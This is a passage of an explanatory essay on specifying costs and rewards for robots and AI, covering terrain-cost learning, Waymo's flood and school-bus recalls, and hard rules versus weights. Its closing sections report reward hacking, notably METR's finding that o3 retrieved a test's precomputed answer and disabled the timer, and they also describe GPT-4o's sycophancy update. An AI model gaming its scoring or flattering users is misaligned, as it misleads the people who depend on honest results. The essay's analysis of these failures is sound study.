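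LittleDog's trials took place indoors. Kolter and Ng (2010) explain in *The Stanford LittleDog* that a motion-capture system tracked the robot and that the software received a scanned model of each board. The costs depended on things like slope, roughness and the position of the feet, with no way to enter a change of weather, so a wet board would have had the same costs as a dry one of the same shape. If a foot slipped, the robot quickly replanned using the same costs.

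### Crusher and three years of hand-tuning

Crusher was a large off-road vehicle that could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its engineers had to decide, for example, how far it should push through vegetation to avoid a small ditch. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) compared costs that engineers had tuned by hand with costs learned from human drivers.

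In its simplest form, the method plans a route using its current costs and compares it with the person's route. It raises the cost of terrain that the planned route crosses more and lowers the cost of terrain that the person's route crosses more. It also requires the person's route to have a lower total cost than other routes by a margin, which rules out setting every cost to zero.

Suppose grass and pebbles both start at a cost of 1 per metre, and the owner demonstrates the pebble path on a wet day. The planner would have crossed 20 metres of grass, but the owner crossed 30 metres of pebbles. With a step size of 0.01, and leaving out the margin, the cost of grass rises by 0.2 to 1.2 and the cost of pebbles falls by 0.3 to 0.7. The grass path now costs 24 and the pebble path 21, so the planner chooses the pebble path too. If the owner then demonstrates the grass path on a dry day, the same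 rule returns both costs to 1. Without a feature for wetness, the method can keep repeating this cycle.

Three operators recorded Crusher's example drives over several months, in varied weather, and the method fitted a single cost function to all of them. Weather could affect the costs only through what the cameras and laser sensors registered. An operator who wanted different costs for rain would have had to record new drives and repeat the learning.

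Silver and colleagues also had to allow for imperfect drivers. A driver may pass an obstacle on the left when the right side is slightly shorter. No positive cost for the surrounding grass can give the longer route a lower total cost, so the basic method keeps lowering the cost of grass. They corrected this by giving cost increases and decreases equal influence. They also let the software shift each example slightly within a narrow corridor and discard moments that didn't fit the rest of a drive, such as when a driver headed into a dead end before being able to see it.

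The first comparison used terrain costs based on satellite images. For a 2-square-kilometre site, an expert needed an hour to classify the ground and tune the costs by hand, but only 12 minutes to draw example routes for the system to learn from. The learned map also matched new routes better, with an error of 0.43 compared with 0.56 for the hand-tuned map, where 0 is a perfect match. On two field courses, Crusher drove 2 to 3 per cent further with the learned map, but its onboard system recorded total terrain costs that were 23 per cent lower on one course and 15 per cent lower on the other. The onboard system still used the engineers' hand-tuned costs, so the learned map did better by their own standard.

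The engineers had worked on those onboard costs for more than three years and recorded 145 changes to the structure of the cost function and over 300 to its parameters. The learned replacement needed about 3 kilometres of driving and a few hours of people's time.

| Onboard costs | Average speed commanded (m/s) | Safety stops in 295 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 8 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 16 |
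| Learned with the short-range planner | 3.28 | 10 |
| Same, with examples adjusted to that planner | 3.39 | 9 |

The last version was faster than the hand-tuned one and had about as many safety stops. The version with twice as many stops had learned its costs using a planner that didn't account for how sharply the vehicle can turn, and those costs were too low to keep the real vehicle away from obstacles. A learned cost may work for only some planners, just as the grass penalty suited only a short-sighted robot.

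### A thousand kilometres of other people's drives

Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, collected far more driving without asking anyone for demonstrations. They combined 1,130 kilometres of GPS tracks that people had uploaded to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project, with satellite images and aerial laser scans. About two-thirds of the tracks' distance was more than 5 metres from any mapped road or trail.

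The method treats driven ground as passable and all other ground as unknown, because ground without tracks may still be passable. Tracks alone turned out to provide too little information. In 73 cases where drivers had a popular route and a rarely used one between the same two points, a network trained only on tracks scored the two almost equally, 0.019 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Rules that use laser scans to lower the scores of steep slopes, sudden drops and vegetation widened the gap to 0.124. Adding mapped roads and the combined record of past tracks widened it to 0.200. Much of the map's ability to distinguish good ground from merely passable ground therefore came from rules that engineers had chosen.

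The field trial used a wheeled robot called the Warthog at two sites in Texas. On four routes, the team ran it both with and without the long-range map. With the map, the robot drove 5.5 per cent further than a human operator and needed 2 interventions. Without it, the robot drove 13.9 per cent further than the operator and needed 14 interventions. On one route without the map, it climbed an embankment and came dangerously close to a lake.

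This is good evidence that a robot benefits from information beyond the range of its own sensors, but any reasonable overhead map might have helped. An offline test on 356 recorded drives is a fairer comparison with hand-set costs. The researchers planned four routes on each map and kept the one closest to the driven route. The greatest distance between that route and the driven one averaged 61 metres for the learned map and 68 metres for a hand-designed map, which had the advantage of being tuned separately for each site.

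The team gathered its data in different seasons, but the network has no input for season or weather, and Viswanath and colleagues acknowledge that a static map can't follow seasonal changes in terrain. During a trip, the robot can only mark a blocked spot and plan around it, as it did when it met a heap of sand. If it rains on one day in four and the garden's owner crosses the lawn only on dry days, three-quarters of the tracks will cross the lawn, and a map learned from them would mark it as good ground all year.

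### A questionnaire that sets the caution

People also differ in the risks they will take. In *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built PATH-Net, which recommends routes and speeds to remote drivers of an off-road vehicle. Before driving, each operator answers five questions about their confidence in their own control and how they weigh speed against safety. The total score puts the operator in an aggressive, neutral or conservative group.

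A neural network trained on human drives predicts five cost maps and five speed maps for the same ground. In each map cell, the conservative setting uses the highest of the five costs and the lowest of the five speeds. The neutral setting averages the three highest costs and uses the middle speed. The aggressive setting averages all five costs and uses the highest speed.

Suppose the five predictions for a metre of wet grass are 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.6, and all five for pebbles are 1.5. The grass path then costs 34 under the aggressive setting, 41 under the neutral one and 52 under the conservative one, while the pebble path costs 45 under all three. Only the conservative owner's robot takes the pebbles. But if the cameras can't distinguish wet grass from dry, the predictions will be the same in dry weather, and that robot will avoid the grass then too.

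Meng and colleagues recorded 225 drives by 15 people on a hillside near Beijing. They trained the network on the drives of nine of these people and tested it on one new person from each group. The table shows how far the network's recommended routes were from the ones the new aggressive and conservative drivers took.

| Setting | Distance from aggressive driver's routes (m) | Distance from conservative driver's routes (m) | Recommended speed (m/s) | Smallest gap to an obstacle (m) |
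| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 0.18 |
| Neutral | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Conservative | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Two earlier systems that give everyone the same advice were 0.36 to 0.39 metres away. The questionnaire suited these two drivers, but two people are too few to show that it predicts how bold or careful drivers behave in general. Participants also rated the expected workload at 22 out of 100 with the recommendations and 35 without them. They always gave the rating without recommendations first, so Meng and colleagues don't claim that the recommendations caused the lower rating.

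PATH-Net has no weather input, and its designers leave measurements of wheel slip to future work. The caution setting applies only after the network has made its predictions, so an operator could in principle raise it when it rains, without retraining. But this would raise costs wherever the five predictions disagree, including around ditches and bushes that the rain hasn't affected. The questionnaire measures a general attitude to risk, but an owner who is bold on steep slopes may still be very protective of a lawn.

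### Clicks and typed instructions

Two recent systems let an operator change the cost of a particular terrain during a mission. Both were tested on maps rather than in field trials.

With SPACER, the system that Mao and colleagues developed, the operator clicks on two patches of ground in an image, marks one as better and sets the strength of the preference, α, between 0 and 1. The underlying model converts the strength into a difference in cost:

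cost of worse patch − cost of better patch = ln((1 + α) / (1 − α))

A strength of 0 means no difference, 0.5 means a difference of about 1.1, and 0.9 means about 2.9. A neural network then produces a cost map for the whole image in about 0.06 seconds.

On a wet day in the garden, grass has a cost of 2.6 and pebbles 1.5, a difference of 1.1, and the robot takes the pebbles. Adding 1 to both costs keeps the same difference but gives the grass path the lower total cost, at 72 against 75. The operator's clicks therefore don't determine the route until the overall level of the costs is set. In their tests, Mao and colleagues rescaled each map so that its lowest and highest costs matched the true ones. A garden owner doesn't know the true costs and would need another way to set the level.

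The tests used simulated planning on aerial maps of seven places. SPACER's routes had the lowest extra cost in five of them. In the other two, the earlier rankings-only system did better, with extra costs of 6.8 and 7.7 against SPACER's 25.5 and 16.2. The preferences were calculated from known costs, so the results don't show how well people choose the strength of a preference.

After rain, the operator can click on the grass and the pebbles again and set a new preference without any retraining, but someone has to notice that it has rained. The network uses only colour images, so if a soaked part of the lawn looks like a dry part, the new preference will apply to both.

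*OVERSEEC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator type in their preferences. A language model lists the kinds of ground they mention, and image software finds them in a satellite picture. The language model then writes a short program that gives every cell a cost. Because the output is a program instead of a table, it can handle conditions such as "prefer grass unless it borders a building".

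In one test, which came close to a change of weather, the operator either told the system to avoid a river or told it that the river was dry, and three people drew the routes they would take under each instruction. The system's routes were on average about 15 metres from the routes people drew for the same instruction, and 35 to 89 metres from those drawn for the other. Anyone who can type could therefore enter a flood or a drought within minutes, which none of the other systems allows so directly. The operator has to know whether the ground is wet that day, because the satellite picture can't show it.

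The language model also sets the numerical terrain costs. If the owner types "keep off the wet lawn if you can", the model might make grass 1.2 times as costly as pebbles, in which case the robot would cross the lawn, or twice as costly, in which case it would keep off. The main test score wouldn't reveal the difference, because it uses only the order of preference. With pebbles ranked first, a pebble path of any length gets a perfect score. Rana and colleagues therefore report path length separately, but the owner still has to decide how much extra length is acceptable.

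Viswanath and colleagues tested this system on their recorded drives, using one general instruction for every site. Its routes deviated from the driven ones by up to 78 metres on average, compared with 61 metres for routes from their own map, and tended to take shortcuts over ground that the drivers had avoided. More detailed instructions for each site might have helped.

### Habit, ability and old preferences

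All these methods assume that people's choices are a good guide to what the robot should do. Viswanath and colleagues warn that "driven routes reflect habit and familiarity as well as terrain." Suppose the garden's owner always walks on the pebbles to keep their shoes clean, and steers the robot the same way on a dry day. The robot infers that g is above 1.5p, and the penalty for each dry trip is then 16 units higher than necessary.

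Crusher's filter wouldn't catch this habit, because it removes moments that don't fit the rest of a drive, and a habit does fit. More demonstrations would only make the robot more confident in its estimate, but a different layout could expose the habit. If the owner still chose the pebbles when that path was 60 metres long, the choice would imply that grass costs more than three times as much per metre as pebbles, and an engineer would have good reason to ask why.

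People may also misjudge what the robot can do, as the experts in Austria apparently did with the tracked Rovo3. The GPS tracks in the long-range study came from unknown vehicles, so a hill that an off-road truck can climb may count as passable for a much smaller robot. Practice helps, and PATH-Net's operators averaged more than eight hours of it. LittleDog's expert also had the advantage of correcting steps the robot had actually taken.

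Such misjudgements are another reason for the garden robot to measure slipping itself and use the owner's choices only to set the weights. Silver and colleagues similarly argue that learning from slip and roughness can provide useful inputs to a cost function but doesn't determine which terrain the robot should prefer.

The most serious weather-related objection is that a robot may take a preference someone gave on a dry day and reuse it in different weather without alerting anyone. None of these systems stores the weather along with the preference, and none of the studies compares the same people's choices on the same ground in wet and dry conditions.

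This danger remains even when preferences are easy to change. In August, an operator might type that the river is dry and save the cost map. If someone loads that map in November, the planner may send the robot into the water.

One remedy is for the robot to store the conditions with each preference and ask again when they change. A garden robot with a moisture sensor could ask the owner for a route on the first soaked day and reuse the answer on later ones. The surface and the soil can each be wet or dry, so the robot would need four separate answers. But a robot that checks only for moisture would still use the terrain costs it learned on dry days on the first frosty morning.

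## What deployed machines show and why the problem reaches beyond robots

The best public records of weather changing what a machine should do come from driverless taxis. Companies in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has filed several reports since 2025. In them, Waymo describes what its cars "prioritise" but doesn't say whether those priorities come from weights, fixed rules or a trained network. A "reward fault" here therefore means any error in how much one consideration counts against another.

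### A car that slowed for the water and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), and Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the same software.

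The car detected the water, which rules out the simplest perception fault. It may still have misjudged the depth. Or it may have estimated the depth correctly but underestimated the water's effect on the car, which is a fault in the dynamics model. Or it may have predicted the danger correctly but given it too little weight against the disadvantages of stopping on a fast road.

A car that underestimates a danger can behave just like one that penalises the danger too lightly, so the two errors are hard to tell apart by watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping has a penalty of 20, being swept away has a penalty of 1,000, and the true chance of being swept away is 5 per cent. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 50, so the car should stop. A car with the right penalties that put the chance at 1 per cent would calculate an expected penalty of 10 and drive on. So would a car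 that had the right chance but a penalty of only 200 for being swept away.

Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the accident to a decision system with no condition that forced a stop, but Waymo's filing does not give that explanation. Waymo describes the defect as specific to faster roads, which hints at a trade-off. A stationary car is itself a hazard on those roads, so the software may have penalized stopping more heavily there, though this is only a guess.

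On the day of the accident, Waymo first responded by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This did not change how the cars assess water. In a statement published by Traffic Technology Today, Waymo described the response as "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur." In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, noted that the permanent remedy was still under development.

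### Rain that came before the warning

The restrictions failed in Atlanta a month later. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one Waymo had to be recovered from the floods on 20 May and a handful of others were held up (AJC, 2026). Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the paper, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times and took two and a half hours to make a 20-minute trip.

The car first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it stopped in deep water in the right-hand lane under a bridge, while other cars were getting through the shallower left-hand lane. Driving into the flooded road at normal speed looks most like a perception fault, because the San Antonio car slowed when it detected water. Pulling into the car park suggests a fallback whose designers assumed that the side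 of the road is safer than the road. The choice of lane could have come from any of the three faults, and a passenger's account isn't enough to tell which.

Waymo told AJC that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued an advisory, and that such alerts are only one of its inputs. A garden robot has the same difficulty if it checks for rain when it needs to know whether the soil is wet. A rule based on an indirect sign of danger fails when the sign and the danger don't occur together. Waymo didn't answer when AJC asked what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road.

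By 21 May, Waymo had paused service in Atlanta and four Texas cities, according to The Next Web, and San Antonio had been without service since late April. Waymo paused service in Texas as a precaution against forecast storms, the Associated Press reported in *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (San Mateo Daily Journal, 2026).

In November, a Waymo in San Francisco had the opposite problem when it stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger elsewhere in the city reported spending an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times as it met flooded streets. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. on November 18 and said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay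 Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Four days later, the city's mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause again from the next day, ahead of another storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

The car on Oak Street was probably safe where it stood, but it held up everyone behind it. Whether it was wrong to stop depends on how deep the water was and how much other people's delay should count. It isn't clear from the accounts whether Waymo had changed its flood software since April, so blaming the recall for the blockage would be unfair.

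Waymo's winter plans similarly combine adaptation with limits. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when grip falls. This deals with perception and dynamics, the parts of the problem that more data can improve. Even so, a spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo would pause during snowfall for now.

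### Two recalls where Waymo named the priorities

The filings most informative about priorities are unrelated to weather. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car waited behind or beside the bus, its software would determine that it might be obstructing the bus and move it out of the way.

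The feature had been there for some time, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The old software seldom calculated that the car was in a bus's way, so the two priorities didn't conflict and nobody had to rank them. The new predictions brought them into conflict. A better or merely different model of the world can expose an existing fault in the priorities, much as a better route planner made a harmless grass penalty harmful in the garden.

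Waymo's remedy was to rank waiting for the school bus above keeping out of its way, but this may not have been enough. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began to examine the remedy in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo installed it. The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the period since the remedy is about four times as long as the period between the August release and the remedy. But cars evidently kept passing school buses, whether for the same reason or another.

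The second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerns cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones. On one day in May 2026, seven of them passed between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. The first is a reward fault and the second is a perception fault. Waymo had all the recordings but didn't specify whether one or both were responsible. Its remedy addressed both faults and also made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Changing both was sensible, but it means we can't tell from the remedy's success or failure which fault mattered more.

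In November, Waymo issued another recall over closed motorway lanes, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported. The recall came days after California barred Waymo's cars from the state's motorways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

### Why makers reach for a hard rule

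After the San Antonio flood, Waymo limited where its cars could go instead of raising the weight they give to water. There are good reasons to start with limits. Waymo put them in place the same day, and anyone can check from a car's location whether it stayed within them. A limit on flood-prone roads also leaves the car's behaviour everywhere else unchanged, while a new weight would also change how it drives on other roads.

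The invented flood numbers illustrate that last point. If an engineer raises the penalty from 200 to 1,000, the car correctly stops at the 5 per cent risk. But suppose the car also wrongly puts the risk from large, harmless puddles at 3 per cent. Under the old setting, the expected penalty for driving through a puddle was 6, so the car kept going. Under the new one it is 30, which exceeds the penalty of 20 for stopping, so the car stops at every large puddle.

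Robot lawnmowers have used a simpler hard rule for years. Worx sells Landroid mowers with a rain sensor that sends them back to their dock, where they stay for a set time after the rain. The delay is normally three hours, but the owner can change it. It roughly accounts for wet ground, which the rain sensor can't measure. Husqvarna builds its Automower machines to work in the rain, although it recommends mowing dry grass for the best cut. The two policies reflect different choices about what an owner is likely to mind, and neither is a fault.

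The garden robot could follow a similar rule and keep to the pebbles during rain and for three hours afterwards. This saves 7 units per trip on soaked ground and wastes 3 after a short shower on hard soil, so the rule is worth having if more than 30 per cent of the trips it affects are on soaked ground. The robot then needs no weight for lawn damage, but whoever chooses the three hours still has to judge how much a torn lawn matters compared with a longer walk.

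A hard rule behaves like a penalty so large that nothing can outweigh it. This works as long as an acceptable alternative exists. If a car must never enter standing water and every street ahead has some, it stops in the road or pulls over repeatedly.

The limits also burden people outside the system. When Waymo suspends its service, its passengers find another way to travel, often in a car with a human driver. Barmann notes that the San Francisco fire department rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater on the morning of the Oak Street blockage. A suspended robotaxi service has no accidents, but that alone doesn't make travel in the city safer, and none of these records measures how a suspension affects overall safety.

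### When the optimiser finds the gap

Waymo's engineers learned about gaps in their software when storms, buses and road works exposed them, but a strong optimiser can find such gaps without events like these.

The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described for OpenAI in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would go with finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

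METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a more sophisticated case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. The model wrote code that searched the running test program for the correct answer, which the test had already calculated, and returned that answer instead of doing the work. The code also stopped the timer from waiting for the calculation to finish. The model exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of runs in one set of METR's research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of runs in a larger set of software tasks. METR suggests that the rates differed partly because the model could read the scoring code in the first set.

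The boat, the model and the garden robot go wrong in the same way. The designer checks the reward against the situations they thought of, and in those a high score does go with good results. The optimiser searches far more plans than the designer considered and keeps the one that scores highest. If even a few of those plans score well for the wrong reason, a longer search is more likely to end on one of them.

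Suppose one plan in a thousand is an exploit and the reward scores it above every legitimate plan. An optimiser that tries 10 plans at random finds an exploit about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100 per cent. The reward is the same in all three cases, but a designer who tested it with the weakest optimiser would probably judge it sound. Real optimisers don't search at random, but those that learn from their scores tend to find exploits sooner. Pan and colleagues' larger networks, for example, parked a car on the ramp to speed up the main road.

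The theorem about omitted features also shows that the harm can keep growing as the search goes on. Getting the reward right therefore matters more when optimisation is stronger. It also matters more when the system can take more kinds of action. A model that can read and rewrite files on the computer that scores it has far more ways to exploit a flawed reward than a route planner choosing between two paths.

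### From detailed instructions to values

Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they specify behavior in prose. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Like a reward function or a contract, the document has to cover situations its writers haven't seen, and it can't list them all.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its stated reason, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), was that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means that models should serve what people value and treat an instruction as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. Inverse reward design treats a written reward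 in a similar way. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

OpenAI keeps the firm boundaries and human oversight. Like Waymo, it uses hard rules where a mistake would be worst and leaves the rest to judgement. But five values can conflict just as two terrain penalties can, and naming the values doesn't determine how much of one to give up for another. OpenAI is relying on its models having already learned something about these trade-offs from the enormous amount of human writing in their training data.

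### How much learned common sense helps

That reliance is reasonable, and it is the best reason to expect reward specification to become less of a problem. Much of the difficulty in the garden came from facts the owner didn't think to mention, such as that soaked lawns tear. People have written those facts down many times, so a robot that uses a language model doesn't need its owner to list them. It also doesn't need a rule about vases to infer that someone who wants boxes moved doesn't want the vase broken.

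Experiments support this. In *TidyBot*, Jimmy Wu and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a few examples of where a person puts things, such as yellow shirts in a drawer and dark purple ones in a closet. The model summarised the examples as a general rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. Its rules gave the right place for 91 per cent of new objects in a written test, and a real robot using such rules put away 85 per cent of objects correctly, without anyone writing a reward for each one. The satellite-map system that could respond to "the river is dry" made similar use of what a language model already knew.

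Human driving also contains useful information. Under the bridge in Atlanta, a car that followed the traffic would have taken the left-hand lane and got through. The Next Web suggests, based on the floods, that systems that learn from driving data may do better than those with hand-written rules, and it contrasts Waymo with the London company Wayve. But it gives no figures for how Wayve's cars handle water, and Waymo says its own software learns from experience and from other road users. Some human drivers also steer into floods, as the rescues by firefighters in San Francisco showed.

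These systems learn which things matter, and in which direction, more readily than how much they matter to a particular owner. A language model can predict that most people would mind a torn lawn, but not that this owner is about to dig it up for a pond. Common sense therefore reduces the number of forgotten features more than it reduces the need to specify weights. It should also help a robot judge when to ask.

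Learning from human data does not remove the reward either. A language model first learns to predict text, which favours what people would probably write over what would help the reader. Developers then usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic tests. Each stage has an objective, even if nobody explicitly stated what the finished system should do.

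In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what can go wrong in the second stage. They used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' ratings. At first, ratings from both the smaller models and the large model rose. With more optimisation, the smaller models' ratings kept rising while the large model's began to fall. Making the smaller models larger and training them on more ratings delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Using a model as the judge let the researchers measure this gap, but real people's ratings are presumably harder to imitate.

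OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company's standard tests before release had looked good. GPT-4o had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including plenty about flatterers, but its behaviour still changed when the balance between two training signals shifted.

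The o3 case is even stronger evidence against the view that understanding people is enough. After the model had exploited a test, METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. The boat in CoastRunners had no information about the purpose of a race, so a system with more knowledge might have finished the course. But o3 could describe the user's intention correctly, and its training had still produced a model that pursued the score.
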